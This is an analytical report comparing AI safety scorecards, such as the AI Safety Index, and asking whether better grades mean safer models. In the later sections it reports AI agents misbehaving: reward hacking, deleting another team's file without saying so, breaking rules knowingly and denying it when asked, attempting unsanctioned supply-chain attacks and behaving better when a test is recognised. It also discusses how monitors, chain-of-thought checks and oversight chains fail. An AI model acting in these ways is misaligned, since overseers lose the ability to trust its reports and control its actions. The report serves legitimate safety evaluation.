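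The Future of Life Institute keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential, it says, to get candid assessments. This is a good reason to withhold names, especially since panel members may work with these companies or train their future employees, but a weaker reason to withhold the spread of the grades. A final grade of D+ could mean that three reviewers all gave a D+ and agree the company is doing badly, or that they gave B-, D+ and F and have no common view. The Institute could publish the number of graders and the highest and lowest grade in each domain without identifying anyone.

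Reviewers also decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The Institute wants them to be able to emphasize what they consider most critical, and it admits that this is in tension with consistency. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral also sought defence work, but reviewers explicitly took military work into account only for Anthropic. Anthropic still got the best grade for current harms, but its lead in that domain may have been smaller than it should have been.

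Fixed weights like SaferAI's would prevent this kind of inconsistency, but they would also let a company recover some marks for a severe failure by doing well on watermarks and privacy. The reviewers allege, for example, that xAI generated sexual images of children on a large scale. Reviewers with discretion can fail a company for that regardless of its other results, and the panel gave xAI an F for current harms.

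The last objection is that the Index judges Chinese companies by Western habits. When Zhipu AI and DeepSeek received failing grades in July 2025, the Institute noted that it was grading companies on self-governance and public disclosure, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. From the next edition on, it gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, covering binding rules, voluntary standards and drafts. It also added Yi Zeng to the panel. Both companies' scores rose by at least half a point in that edition, and reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for the watermarks that Chinese law requires.

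By July 2026 the two companies' scores had fallen again, although reviewers still had the legal summaries. Chinese law can't explain the failing grades for risk assessment, because China has no binding national rules that explicitly address the most extreme risks from advanced AI. A Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk applications, but it doesn't apply to models from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. On current harms, where Chinese law requires more, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, better than Meta's D-. So the comparison is probably fairly sound on preparation for catastrophe but unfair on governance, because Chinese companies may answer to regulators in ways that outsiders can't see.

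## Why does every developer score badly on existential safety?

No developer got better than a D+ for existential safety in the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, and six of the nine failed. The top grade was slightly higher than in 2025, when no company got more than a D in either edition, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Developers may score badly because they haven't done work they could have done, or because the Index requires something nobody knows how to do. The explanation varies by requirement. Any company could publish a firm rule for when it will stop, but none could currently prove that it would keep control of a superintelligent system.

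### What the Index asks for

One of the domain's four indicators covers a company's strategy for superintelligence. The others cover how it monitors the models it uses internally, how much technical safety research it publishes, and how it supports outside safety researchers.

The strategy indicator is the most demanding. The Future of Life Institute wants each company to publish a technical plan for alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend) and control (preventing serious harm even if alignment fails). The plan should be "highly likely to solve" the core problems very soon, because several companies expect AGI within two to five years. Each company should also be able to show that it would detect a misaligned system and stop it from escaping, and should have decided in advance how to respond to serious warning signs.

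The Institute also asks for clear criteria for halting development or deployment. It wants a roadmap to defences that could hold off terrorists and well-resourced states, with those defences ready before the company builds anything critically dangerous. Finally, it asks companies to explain how they would govern superintelligence or let society control it, how they would keep insiders from seizing power with it, and how people would share in the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment.

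The grading sheets have a column for a "quantitative safety plan", meaning a numerical limit on the chance that alignment or control fails. The Institute found no public plan of this kind from any of the nine companies.

Under the grading scale, an A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards, and a B requires technical methods that are likely to prevent catastrophe. A C is for a basic strategy with few measurable safeguards, a D is for vague or incomplete plans, and an F is for companies that have no credible strategy or increase the risk of catastrophe. Reviewers could therefore have failed Anthropic and OpenAI just for advancing the technology so fast. Several accused both companies of "risking an irreversible loss of control", but the average grade was still a D+.

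### The evidence behind the grades

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | Monitoring of internal use | Support for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D (1.22) | D+ | 46 | Promises to log and search all critical AI development | Fellowships, mentors, free model use |
| OpenAI | D (1.00) | D+ | 28 | Monitors its internal coding agents | $7.5 million for a British-run fund, mentors, free model use |
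| Google DeepMind | D (1.15) | D | 40 | Will add safeguards if a risk assessment calls for them | Fund of $5–15 million a year, mentors |
| Meta | F (0.33) | F | 9 | Promises regular assessments of internal use | Early access for outside testers |
| Z.ai | F (0.33) | F | 0 | Logs and analyses internal use | Open model weights |
| Alibaba Cloud | F (0.00) | F | 4 | No public plan | Open model weights |
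| xAI | F (0.40) | F | 0 | No public plan | None found |
| DeepSeek | F (0.00) | F | 0 | No public plan | Open model weights |
| Mistral | – | F | 0 | No public plan | Open model weights |

The panel found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which scored higher because of their research and their support for outsiders. So a D+ is closer to an F for strategy, raised by credit for other work, than to a grade for a weak plan.

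That credit depends partly on a crude measure, a count of publications. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch compiled the list, and the Institute extended it. It includes work that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks and leaves out model cards and papers on hallucination. Anthropic's count rose from seven publications in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell from 13 to nine. But the count doesn't distinguish a breakthrough from a minor result, or work that would help with superintelligence from work that helps only with today's models.

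The credit for open weights is harder to defend. Outside researchers can learn a lot from a model they can run and alter themselves, but everyone else can run and alter it too, and the company can't take it back. It seems particularly odd to count such a release in a company's favour in a domain about keeping control. Two reviewers in the December 2025 edition questioned whether releasing weights did more good than harm.

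Some companies that failed had done more than others. Meta's new framework covers loss of control through two scenarios in which critical control mechanisms fail. It also lists wider concerns, such as AI systems acquiring resources or people losing the skills to oversee them, but includes no binding commitment to assess these. Z.ai told the Institute that it had an internal strategy, which outsiders can't grade. The Institute found early efforts at xAI but no sign that they had continued.

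The grade doesn't measure how much danger a company creates. In the grading sheets, the Institute calls Anthropic arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence. Mistral has no plan, but it is much less likely to build superintelligence first.

### Google DeepMind's technical plan

The most detailed technical proposal is probably *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the April 2025 plan from Google DeepMind's safety team. The Future of Life Institute summarizes it for the panel. The team names four kinds of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and focuses on technical ways to address the first two.

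The team proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first aims to make the model itself aligned, and the second secures the system around it to limit the damage if it isn't. Both support a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a deployment is safe. A developer can make an "inability case", arguing that the model isn't capable of the harm, or a "control case", arguing that its safeguards would catch a misaligned model.

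An inability case can't work for superintelligence, which by definition could do nearly anything a person can, so the developer would have to rely on alignment and a control case. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that nobody has demonstrated a control case for a powerful, possibly misaligned model. Most plans for superintelligence also need some form of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The paper reports no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

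The DeepMind proposal therefore comes closest to meeting the Index's requirements for a technical plan, but its most important part is still a research goal. Researchers wrote it, and the Institute distinguishes such proposals from strategies that a company's leadership has adopted. Because it concentrates on technical measures, it also does little to meet the requirements on governance and benefit sharing.

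### Anthropic's plans

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) starts from uncertainty about how hard alignment will be. It describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic futures, and sets out six lines of research that include interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), scalable oversight and tests for dangerous failures. Spreading effort across several methods makes sense when nobody knows which will work. But a company should act very differently in the pessimistic future than in the optimistic one, so it needs some way to tell which it is in.

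Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from mid-2026, considers a future in which AI systems design their own successors. The models might be aligned and capable enough to solve the remaining problems, or wise enough to stop if they couldn't. Alternatively, today's rare cases of misalignment might compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. The company calls the outcome "something we are least certain about" and concedes that it may be impossible to build tools that would show which of the two is happening.

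This is admirably frank, but it isn't a plan, and the essay offers no technical threshold at which Anthropic would stop by itself.

The essay does contain some evidence for one possible route, having AI do the alignment research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored the work by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing.

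However, the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The second limitation matters more for superintelligence. Researchers in the experiment had correct answers to compare with, but nobody will have correct answers about whether a system far beyond human ability is aligned, and a misaligned AI doing the research might produce work that looks right to the people checking it.

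### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI is also betting on AI to help with alignment research. Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit* that the company needs AI systems to work alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment. They think AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

Their plan is stronger on governance than on technical safety. They want shared safety standards and an international organization that could coordinate action against catastrophic risk, including slowing development when necessary. They say that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control" and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. OpenAI repeated the call for standards in September. But the June plan doesn't explain how people would control a system more capable than they are, and it includes no criteria for halting or numerical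 limit on risk.

Altman and Pachocki promise everyone a "personal AGI" and a chance at a meaningful share of the prosperity. OpenAI also has a concrete mechanism for sharing the benefits. Its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds equity in the company, and that stake was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025. The foundation will initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI. This is a lot of money for good causes, but it wouldn't replace the wages of people who lost their jobs.

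OpenAI's earlier statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, gives a reason for having no master plan. The company used to imagine AGI as a single transformative moment, and now sees continuous progress in which it can learn from each system before building the next. Engineers improve most technologies this way, but it works only while people can survive the mistakes, and the Index's existential safety domain is mainly about mistakes they might not survive.

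The panel's evidence on the two companies' strategies includes neither the Anthropic essay nor the OpenAI plan. OpenAI published its plan on 8 June, five days after the Index stopped collecting evidence. The plan probably wouldn't have changed the grade much, given what it leaves out.

### Is "detection is not prevention" a good objection?

The panel objected to the companies' technical methods as well as the gaps in their plans. One reviewer argued at length against interpretability as a main safety strategy, reasoning that "detection is not prevention". The Future of Life Institute's recommendations to Anthropic included treating prevention as seriously as detection.

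The objection is right about harm that can't be undone. Suppose a monitor catches half of a model's attempts to do something forbidden. If the model steals a little computing time on ten occasions, the monitor will almost certainly catch it at least once (the chance is 99.9% if the attempts are independent), and engineers can then shut it down. But if the model needs only one successful attempt to escape for good, it has a 50% chance of getting past the same monitor on its first try.

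But early detection can prevent harm if somebody has to act on it. If a company finds a hidden goal in a model before release and has a binding rule against releasing such models, it prevents whatever the model would have done. So the objection applies most strongly to companies that invest in detection without deciding what they will do with the results. The lack of criteria for halting makes interpretability less useful than it could be.

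The same reviewer complained that interpretability addresses "most" problems rather than all. This appears to refer to Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), which set the goal of reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027. The reviewer is right that "most" is not enough for a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. One answer is to combine several imperfect checks, as Anthropic's Sam Bowman proposes in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). Two checks that each miss 10% of problems would together miss 1% if they fail independently. But a model that recognizes when people are testing it might get past both for the same reason.

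The reviewer's third complaint was that interpretability focuses on the inside of the model and leaves out how people use it. This seems unfair as a criticism of the companies' overall approach, because Google DeepMind's second line of defence covers the system around the model and OpenAI monitors what its agents do as they work.

The case for interpretability is that observing behaviour may never be enough, because an aligned model and a model that behaves well because it expects to be watched could give identical answers in every test. Looking inside them might reveal the difference. Google DeepMind's interpretability team says the field has already uncovered models' secret goals and knowledge and suppressed their awareness of their situation, despite a very incomplete understanding of how the models work. In December 2025, however, the team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks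 fully to more modest, practical aims. Interpretability can therefore find some problems, but it can't yet show that a model has none.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can also read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. One reviewer dismissed this as "an untrustworthy post-hoc fine-tuning method" that companies present as a view of the model's real reasoning.

The reviewer is right that the text may not match the computation that produces the answer. "Post-hoc" is less accurate, because the model writes the text before the answer and can use it to work the answer out. On long, difficult tasks, a model may need to write down intermediate steps to succeed. It would then be hard to keep a plan to deceive someone over many steps entirely out of the text. The text can be useful evidence even if it is incomplete, as an employee's emails are to an investigator.

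The method is fragile, however, because penalizing suspicious thoughts in training may teach a model to hide them. OpenAI and Z.ai both told the Institute that developers should be careful about this kind of training. OpenAI also disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models, despite trying to avoid doing so. It corrected the training process and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less informative. Because such mistakes can happen, and because a future model might not need written reasoning at all, the method is worth using now but is a poor basis for a plan for superintelligence.

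Another reviewer questioned alignment itself, arguing that the largest harms so far have come from alignment "working 'too well'". For example, chatbots have flattered users in a mental health crisis, and obedient models have helped with cyberattacks. The reviewer is right that a model which does what its user wants can be dangerous, but this is a narrow meaning of alignment. A model that encourages a suicidal person isn't doing what its developer intended or what is good for the user. The example therefore shows that companies have aimed for the wrong behavior or failed to produce the behavior they aimed for, but it doesn't show that alignment is unnecessary for more capable systems.

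### What a numerical limit would need

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of superintelligence, which he calls the Compton constant. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 after he and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Tegmark thinks a standard method that several companies agreed on would create political pressure to act on the results.

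*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, is a first attempt at such a method. The researchers had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in simple games, and rated each model's skill as an overseer and as an opponent using Elo, the rating system used in chess. The overseer's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap/400)), where the gap is the opponent's score minus the overseer's. An overseer succeeds 50% of the time when the scores are equal, and about 9% of the time when the opponent leads by 400 points.

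They also modelled a chain of oversight, in which people trust a weak model to check a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of five steps has a 1% chance of failing, the whole chain has about a 4.9% chance of failing.

When the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the best chains succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 9.4% to 13.5% in the three other games. Even the debate result is poor, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. However, overseers in debate improved with general ability while their opponents didn't, whereas opponents gained more than overseers when the task was to inspect computer code. Developers may therefore be able to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer.

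These results fall far short of what other industries require. Engels and colleagues cite American limits of one fatality per 100,000 hours for aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. By their formula, the overseer would need a lead of about 1,600 points to bring the chance of failure at a single check down to 1 in 10,000, which means it would have to be far better at the oversight task than the system it was overseeing.

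The games also don't measure real loss of control. Engels and colleagues point out that the models played a deceptive role only because they were instructed to, that the games were simple, and that failures in a real chain might not be independent. They think the method could produce a real estimate in more realistic settings. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark put the danger from superintelligence at 90% after similar calculations, but given these limitations, that figure isn't strong evidence of the actual risk.

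A credible limit would first need a definition of the event and the period it covers. A 1% chance per generation of models is very different from a 1% chance in total. Engels and colleagues give a formula for a "control half-life", the time after which the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. With a 1% risk per generation and two generations a year, the half-life is about 34 years. If automated research led to a new generation every month, the half-life would be less than six years. Faster development can make the world much less safe even if each generation is as safe as the last.

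The developer would then need evidence that its safeguards rarely fail. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent trials with no failures. The trials would have to closely resemble the real situation, and the model would have to behave as it would if it weren't being tested. For superintelligence, the developer would also have to extrapolate from weaker systems to one that doesn't exist yet, and this would be the least reliable part of the estimate.

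Without such evidence, an estimate of the risk is just an opinion. Engels and colleagues cite an estimate of 10–20% from Amodei, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers the probability negligible. A rough estimate could still be useful if the company publishing it showed its assumptions. A chief executive who thinks the risk is at least 10% is accepting more than 3,000 times the chance that Compton supposedly accepted, and the public might want to know that. But a company might also pick convenient assumptions and publish a reassuring figure that nobody could check.

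### Could anyone pass?

| Requirement | Closest published attempt | What is missing | Could a company meet it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plan for alignment and control | Google DeepMind's two lines of defence | A demonstrated safety case | No |
| Response to warning signs | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Binding consequences | Yes |
| Criteria for halting | OpenAI's promise to halt work at its "Critical" level | A promise that doesn't depend on competitors | Yes |
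| Defence against well-resourced states | Anthropic's security research projects | Evidence that the defences would hold | Partly, at high cost |
| Protection against insiders | Anthropic's proposed controls on even the chief executive | A commitment to adopt them alone | Yes |
| Governance and shared benefits | OpenAI's international body and its foundation | An answer to mass unemployment | Only with governments |
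| Numerical limit on failure | None | A method that works | No |

No developer can earn an A, because it requires quantitative safeguards that nobody can justify. A B is probably unachievable too, since no one can show that a technical method is likely to prevent catastrophe. A C looks achievable, because it requires only general preparedness and a research programme with limited safeguards. A lenient reviewer might say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already qualify. The panel's harsher view is reasonable, because all three have left undone things they could choose to do without any new discovery.

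### No plan, or no known plan?

If developers score badly on existential safety only because none of them has a plan, the companies are at fault and can fix the problem by writing one. Bad publicity should help, and companies that do the work should then get visibly better grades than the rest.

The claim that no adequate plan is known is about the state of the science, and it has more serious consequences. If it's true, pressing companies for a complete strategy would mostly produce longer documents. The grades would be a poor measure of which company is more careful, because all of them would lack the same knowledge. That ignorance wouldn't excuse the companies, because they are choosing to build a technology they don't know how to control. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute recommended that each company either present a credible plan for controlling such systems or make clear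 that it doesn't intend to pursue them. If no credible plan exists, a company can follow that recommendation only by making clear that it won't pursue such systems.

Developers would answer that people will find a plan by doing research on advanced models. That argument has some force, since Anthropic's experiment with automated research needed capable models. But it supports building only as much capability as the research needs, with checks along the way.

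A company can also plan without knowing the solution. It can state what evidence of control it would need before training a much more capable system, who outside the company would judge that evidence, and what it would do if it couldn't get that evidence. When the panel graded the nine developers, none had published such a plan without exceptions or gaps.

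## Do the assessments agree, and does a good grade mean safer AI?

Assessors mostly agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead, but not on who comes next. Models from developers with better grades tend to cheat less in tests. The link is loose, though, because two models from the same company can behave very differently.

### What the smaller scorecards measure

Zach Stein-Perlman runs two websites about developers' safety work, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, and last updated both in September 2025. For AI Lab Watch he collected actions that companies could take to make AI safer, grouped them into categories and gave each company a percentage for each category. These are two of the categories, with the scores that Stein-Perlman (2025) gave in July 2025:

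| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | xAI | Meta | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about risks | 35% | 13% | 32% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

"Planning" means preparing for the possibility that dangerous abilities appear soon and that safety turns out to be hard. This is close to what the AI Safety Index calls existential safety, but the results look quite different. Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26% and OpenAI 0%. In December 2025, the Index panel scored Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI within a quarter of a point of one another.

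Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean, which is a fair question when one person has chosen the actions and scored them.

AI Safety Claims has no ranking. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* finds that the results developers report from their tests for dangerous capabilities mostly don't support their conclusions. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the other, but OpenAI concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats. It did not explain why, or what result would have changed its conclusion.

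He also found signs that companies were getting less out of their models than they could have. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Anthropic reported a score of 21% for Claude 3.6 Sonnet on a set of AI research tasks, but METR had already got 51% from the same model. When outside researchers reran one of Meta's cybersecurity tests and let the model reason in writing and use tools, its score rose from 5% to 100%.

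Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

These findings concern models from 2025, and developers may explain themselves better now. But they show a weakness that a grade can easily miss. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI led the Index's risk assessment domain in July 2026 because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers. More tests are useful, but they don't help much if the company won't say which results would make a model too dangerous to release.

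In December 2025, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton scored 13 companies' disclosures on 100 indicators for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The indicators cover areas such as training data, the model itself and its effects after release. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

The average was 17 points lower than in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the accompanying paper, takes this as a sign that earlier progress had deteriorated. Some of the fall is probably because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic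 and xAI.

The transparency results differ a lot from those of the AI Safety Index. Among the six companies that the Stanford-led team has scored in every edition, OpenAI and Meta held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. Yet OpenAI was second in the AI Safety Index that same month. DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) each scored about twice as high as xAI on transparency, but xAI ranked above both in the Index. IBM scored 95 on transparency, but that doesn't measure how it would handle a dangerous model, and neither the Index nor SaferAI's study of safety frameworks includes IBM.

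### How closely do the rankings match?

The Index and SaferAI's study are the easiest to compare because they cover many of the same companies and both give overall scores. Their publishers released new results on the same day in July 2025, as Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME.

| Developer | Index, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (1st) | 35% (1st) | 2.66 (1st) | 34% (1st) |
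| OpenAI | 2.10 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (3rd) | 20% (4th) | 2.01 (3rd) | 20% (4th) |
| xAI | 1.23 (4th) | 18% (5th) | 0.65 (5th) | 16% (5th) |
| Meta | 1.06 (5th) | 22% (3rd) | 1.32 (4th) | 21% (3rd) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is 1 − 6S ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank.

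For July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each have the same rank in both lists. Google DeepMind and xAI each differ by one place and Meta by two, so S is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

Two assessors who ranked the five companies at random would get a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders give one that high. The agreement also comes mostly from the top two companies. Among the other three, the only ordering the lists share is Google DeepMind above xAI.

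The two assessments aren't independent either, because the Index grades frameworks on SaferAI's four dimensions and both assessors read many of the same company documents.

With the 2026 scores, the correlation rises to 0.9, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But it rises only because Meta and xAI swapped places in the Index. The December 2025 edition, which is closer in time to SaferAI's revised study, still had xAI ahead of Meta by 0.07 points, and using it gives a correlation of 0.7 again. A correlation that changes this much when two companies swap places can't support a strong conclusion.

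The shared indicators matter less than one might expect. The five developers keep the same order in the July 2026 Index if the safety frameworks grade is left out and the other five letter grades are averaged. The two assessments also rank Google DeepMind and Meta differently on safety frameworks, where they overlap most. The panel gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, while SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher. Both companies published new frameworks after SaferAI's scoring closed, which may explain the difference.

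### Do developers with better grades have better-behaved models?

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by passing the checks without doing what the tasks were for, which researchers call reward hacking.

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. This kind of cheating matters for loss of control because, as Faisal notes, Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in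 training went on to misbehave more seriously.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Developer | Developer's Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | OpenAI | C |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Anthropic | C+ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Anthropic | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Google DeepMind | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | Anthropic | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Google DeepMind | C |
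| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | xAI | F |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Google DeepMind | C |

Ranked by their best models here, the developers are in the order OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. This is the Index's order with the top two reversed, so the grades seem somewhat informative about behaviour. The gap between the top two is small. If each scenario was run five times, each model had 125 runs, so 0.8% is one run and 4.1% is about five. Gray Swan's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. OpenAI's lead is probably more than luck, since its models took the first four places, but it wouldn't justify changing either company's grade.

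Google DeepMind's results give a stronger reason to doubt that grades predict behaviour. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so customers can't use a company's grade to decide which of its models to trust. Gemini 3.8 Flash also cheated more often than the Grok model from xAI, which failed the Index.

The ranking also depends on the hazard. In Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Google's newest models were among the most resistant. But when attackers asked for help with chemical weapons, they got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7% of single attempts, compared with 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

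Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, has a written policy on conflicts of interest, and publishes the data for each model and environment. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties don't make the results wrong, though they are a good reason for someone else to repeat a test in which OpenAI came first.

### What published incidents can show

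OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. In July the Index panel had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment.

These cases don't necessarily mean the panel got it wrong. OpenAI published them after the Index had stopped collecting evidence, so the reviewers couldn't have taken them into account. The domain also rewards thorough testing, and a company that looks harder will find more such cases.

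Suppose one company has 20 incidents in a year, notices 18 and publishes all 18. Another has 100, notices 30 and publishes three. The public record would make the first company look six times as bad, though it had a fifth as many incidents. The Index has an indicator for reporting serious incidents, so publishing them should improve a company's grade while also lengthening its public list of incidents.

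The 19 cases show that OpenAI's agents misbehaved even though the company ranked at the top of that domain. They can't establish whether OpenAI's agents misbehave more than xAI's or DeepSeek's, because that would require knowing how many incidents each company had missed or not disclosed, and how much work its agents had done.

Independent collections of incidents have a similar bias. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from METR's own tests of models that developers had shared with it, so a developer that never gives METR access can't appear in that part of the list. The collection is more useful for showing what kinds of misbehaviour occur. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so METR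 thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on the two companies' models had taken unauthorized actions online during a British evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI are the two best-graded developers, but the testers may simply have chosen the most capable models, which can also do more when they break the rules.

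Giving several models the same test avoids much of this trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave five models the same cybersecurity tasks and counted a model as cheating if it went beyond the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Some broke the rules knowingly. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about a prohibited action and then carrying it out.

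A developer's models can also become less safe while its grade stays the same. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks outside its instructions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. The tests were simulated, and the testers had switched off safeguards meant to block such actions, so the result shows what the model would try, not what it could succeed in doing in normal use. A company grade issued once or twice a year would hardly reflect such a change between models.

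### When a good test score misleads

In 2024, Ren and colleagues warned in *Safetywashing* that many benchmarks presented as measures of safety mostly track general capability. They combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into a single score and found that several of the safety benchmarks they checked followed it very closely. A developer could therefore raise its scores on those benchmarks by making its models more capable, and claim progress on safety without having done any separate safety work.

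Some of Gray Swan's results fit this. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But if the developers deliberately trained the newer models not to cheat, that would explain these results equally well. The British results on GPT-6 Astra do not fit, since it is more advanced than its predecessors but behaved worse.

Scores can also look too good because models recognize the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line only lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%.

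This work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed coding task that nobody had designed as a trap. In peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, while Gray Swan measured the same rate for both. If Fable 5.2 behaves better mainly when it suspects a test, its 4.1% rate in Gray Swan's scenarios could understate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

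Training can cause the same problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that when developers report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. To prevent this, Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which should stop a model from learning the answers but not from learning what tests look like in general.

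Cheating is also difficult to detect. The AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to review what the models did, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tries to avoid relying on human or AI judges by planting loopholes in the tasks and using a program to check whether an agent has used them. This makes the count more reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent that finds a different one could still go undetected.

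Finally, most of these tests measure agents working alone, but developers increasingly run agents in large groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six advanced models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

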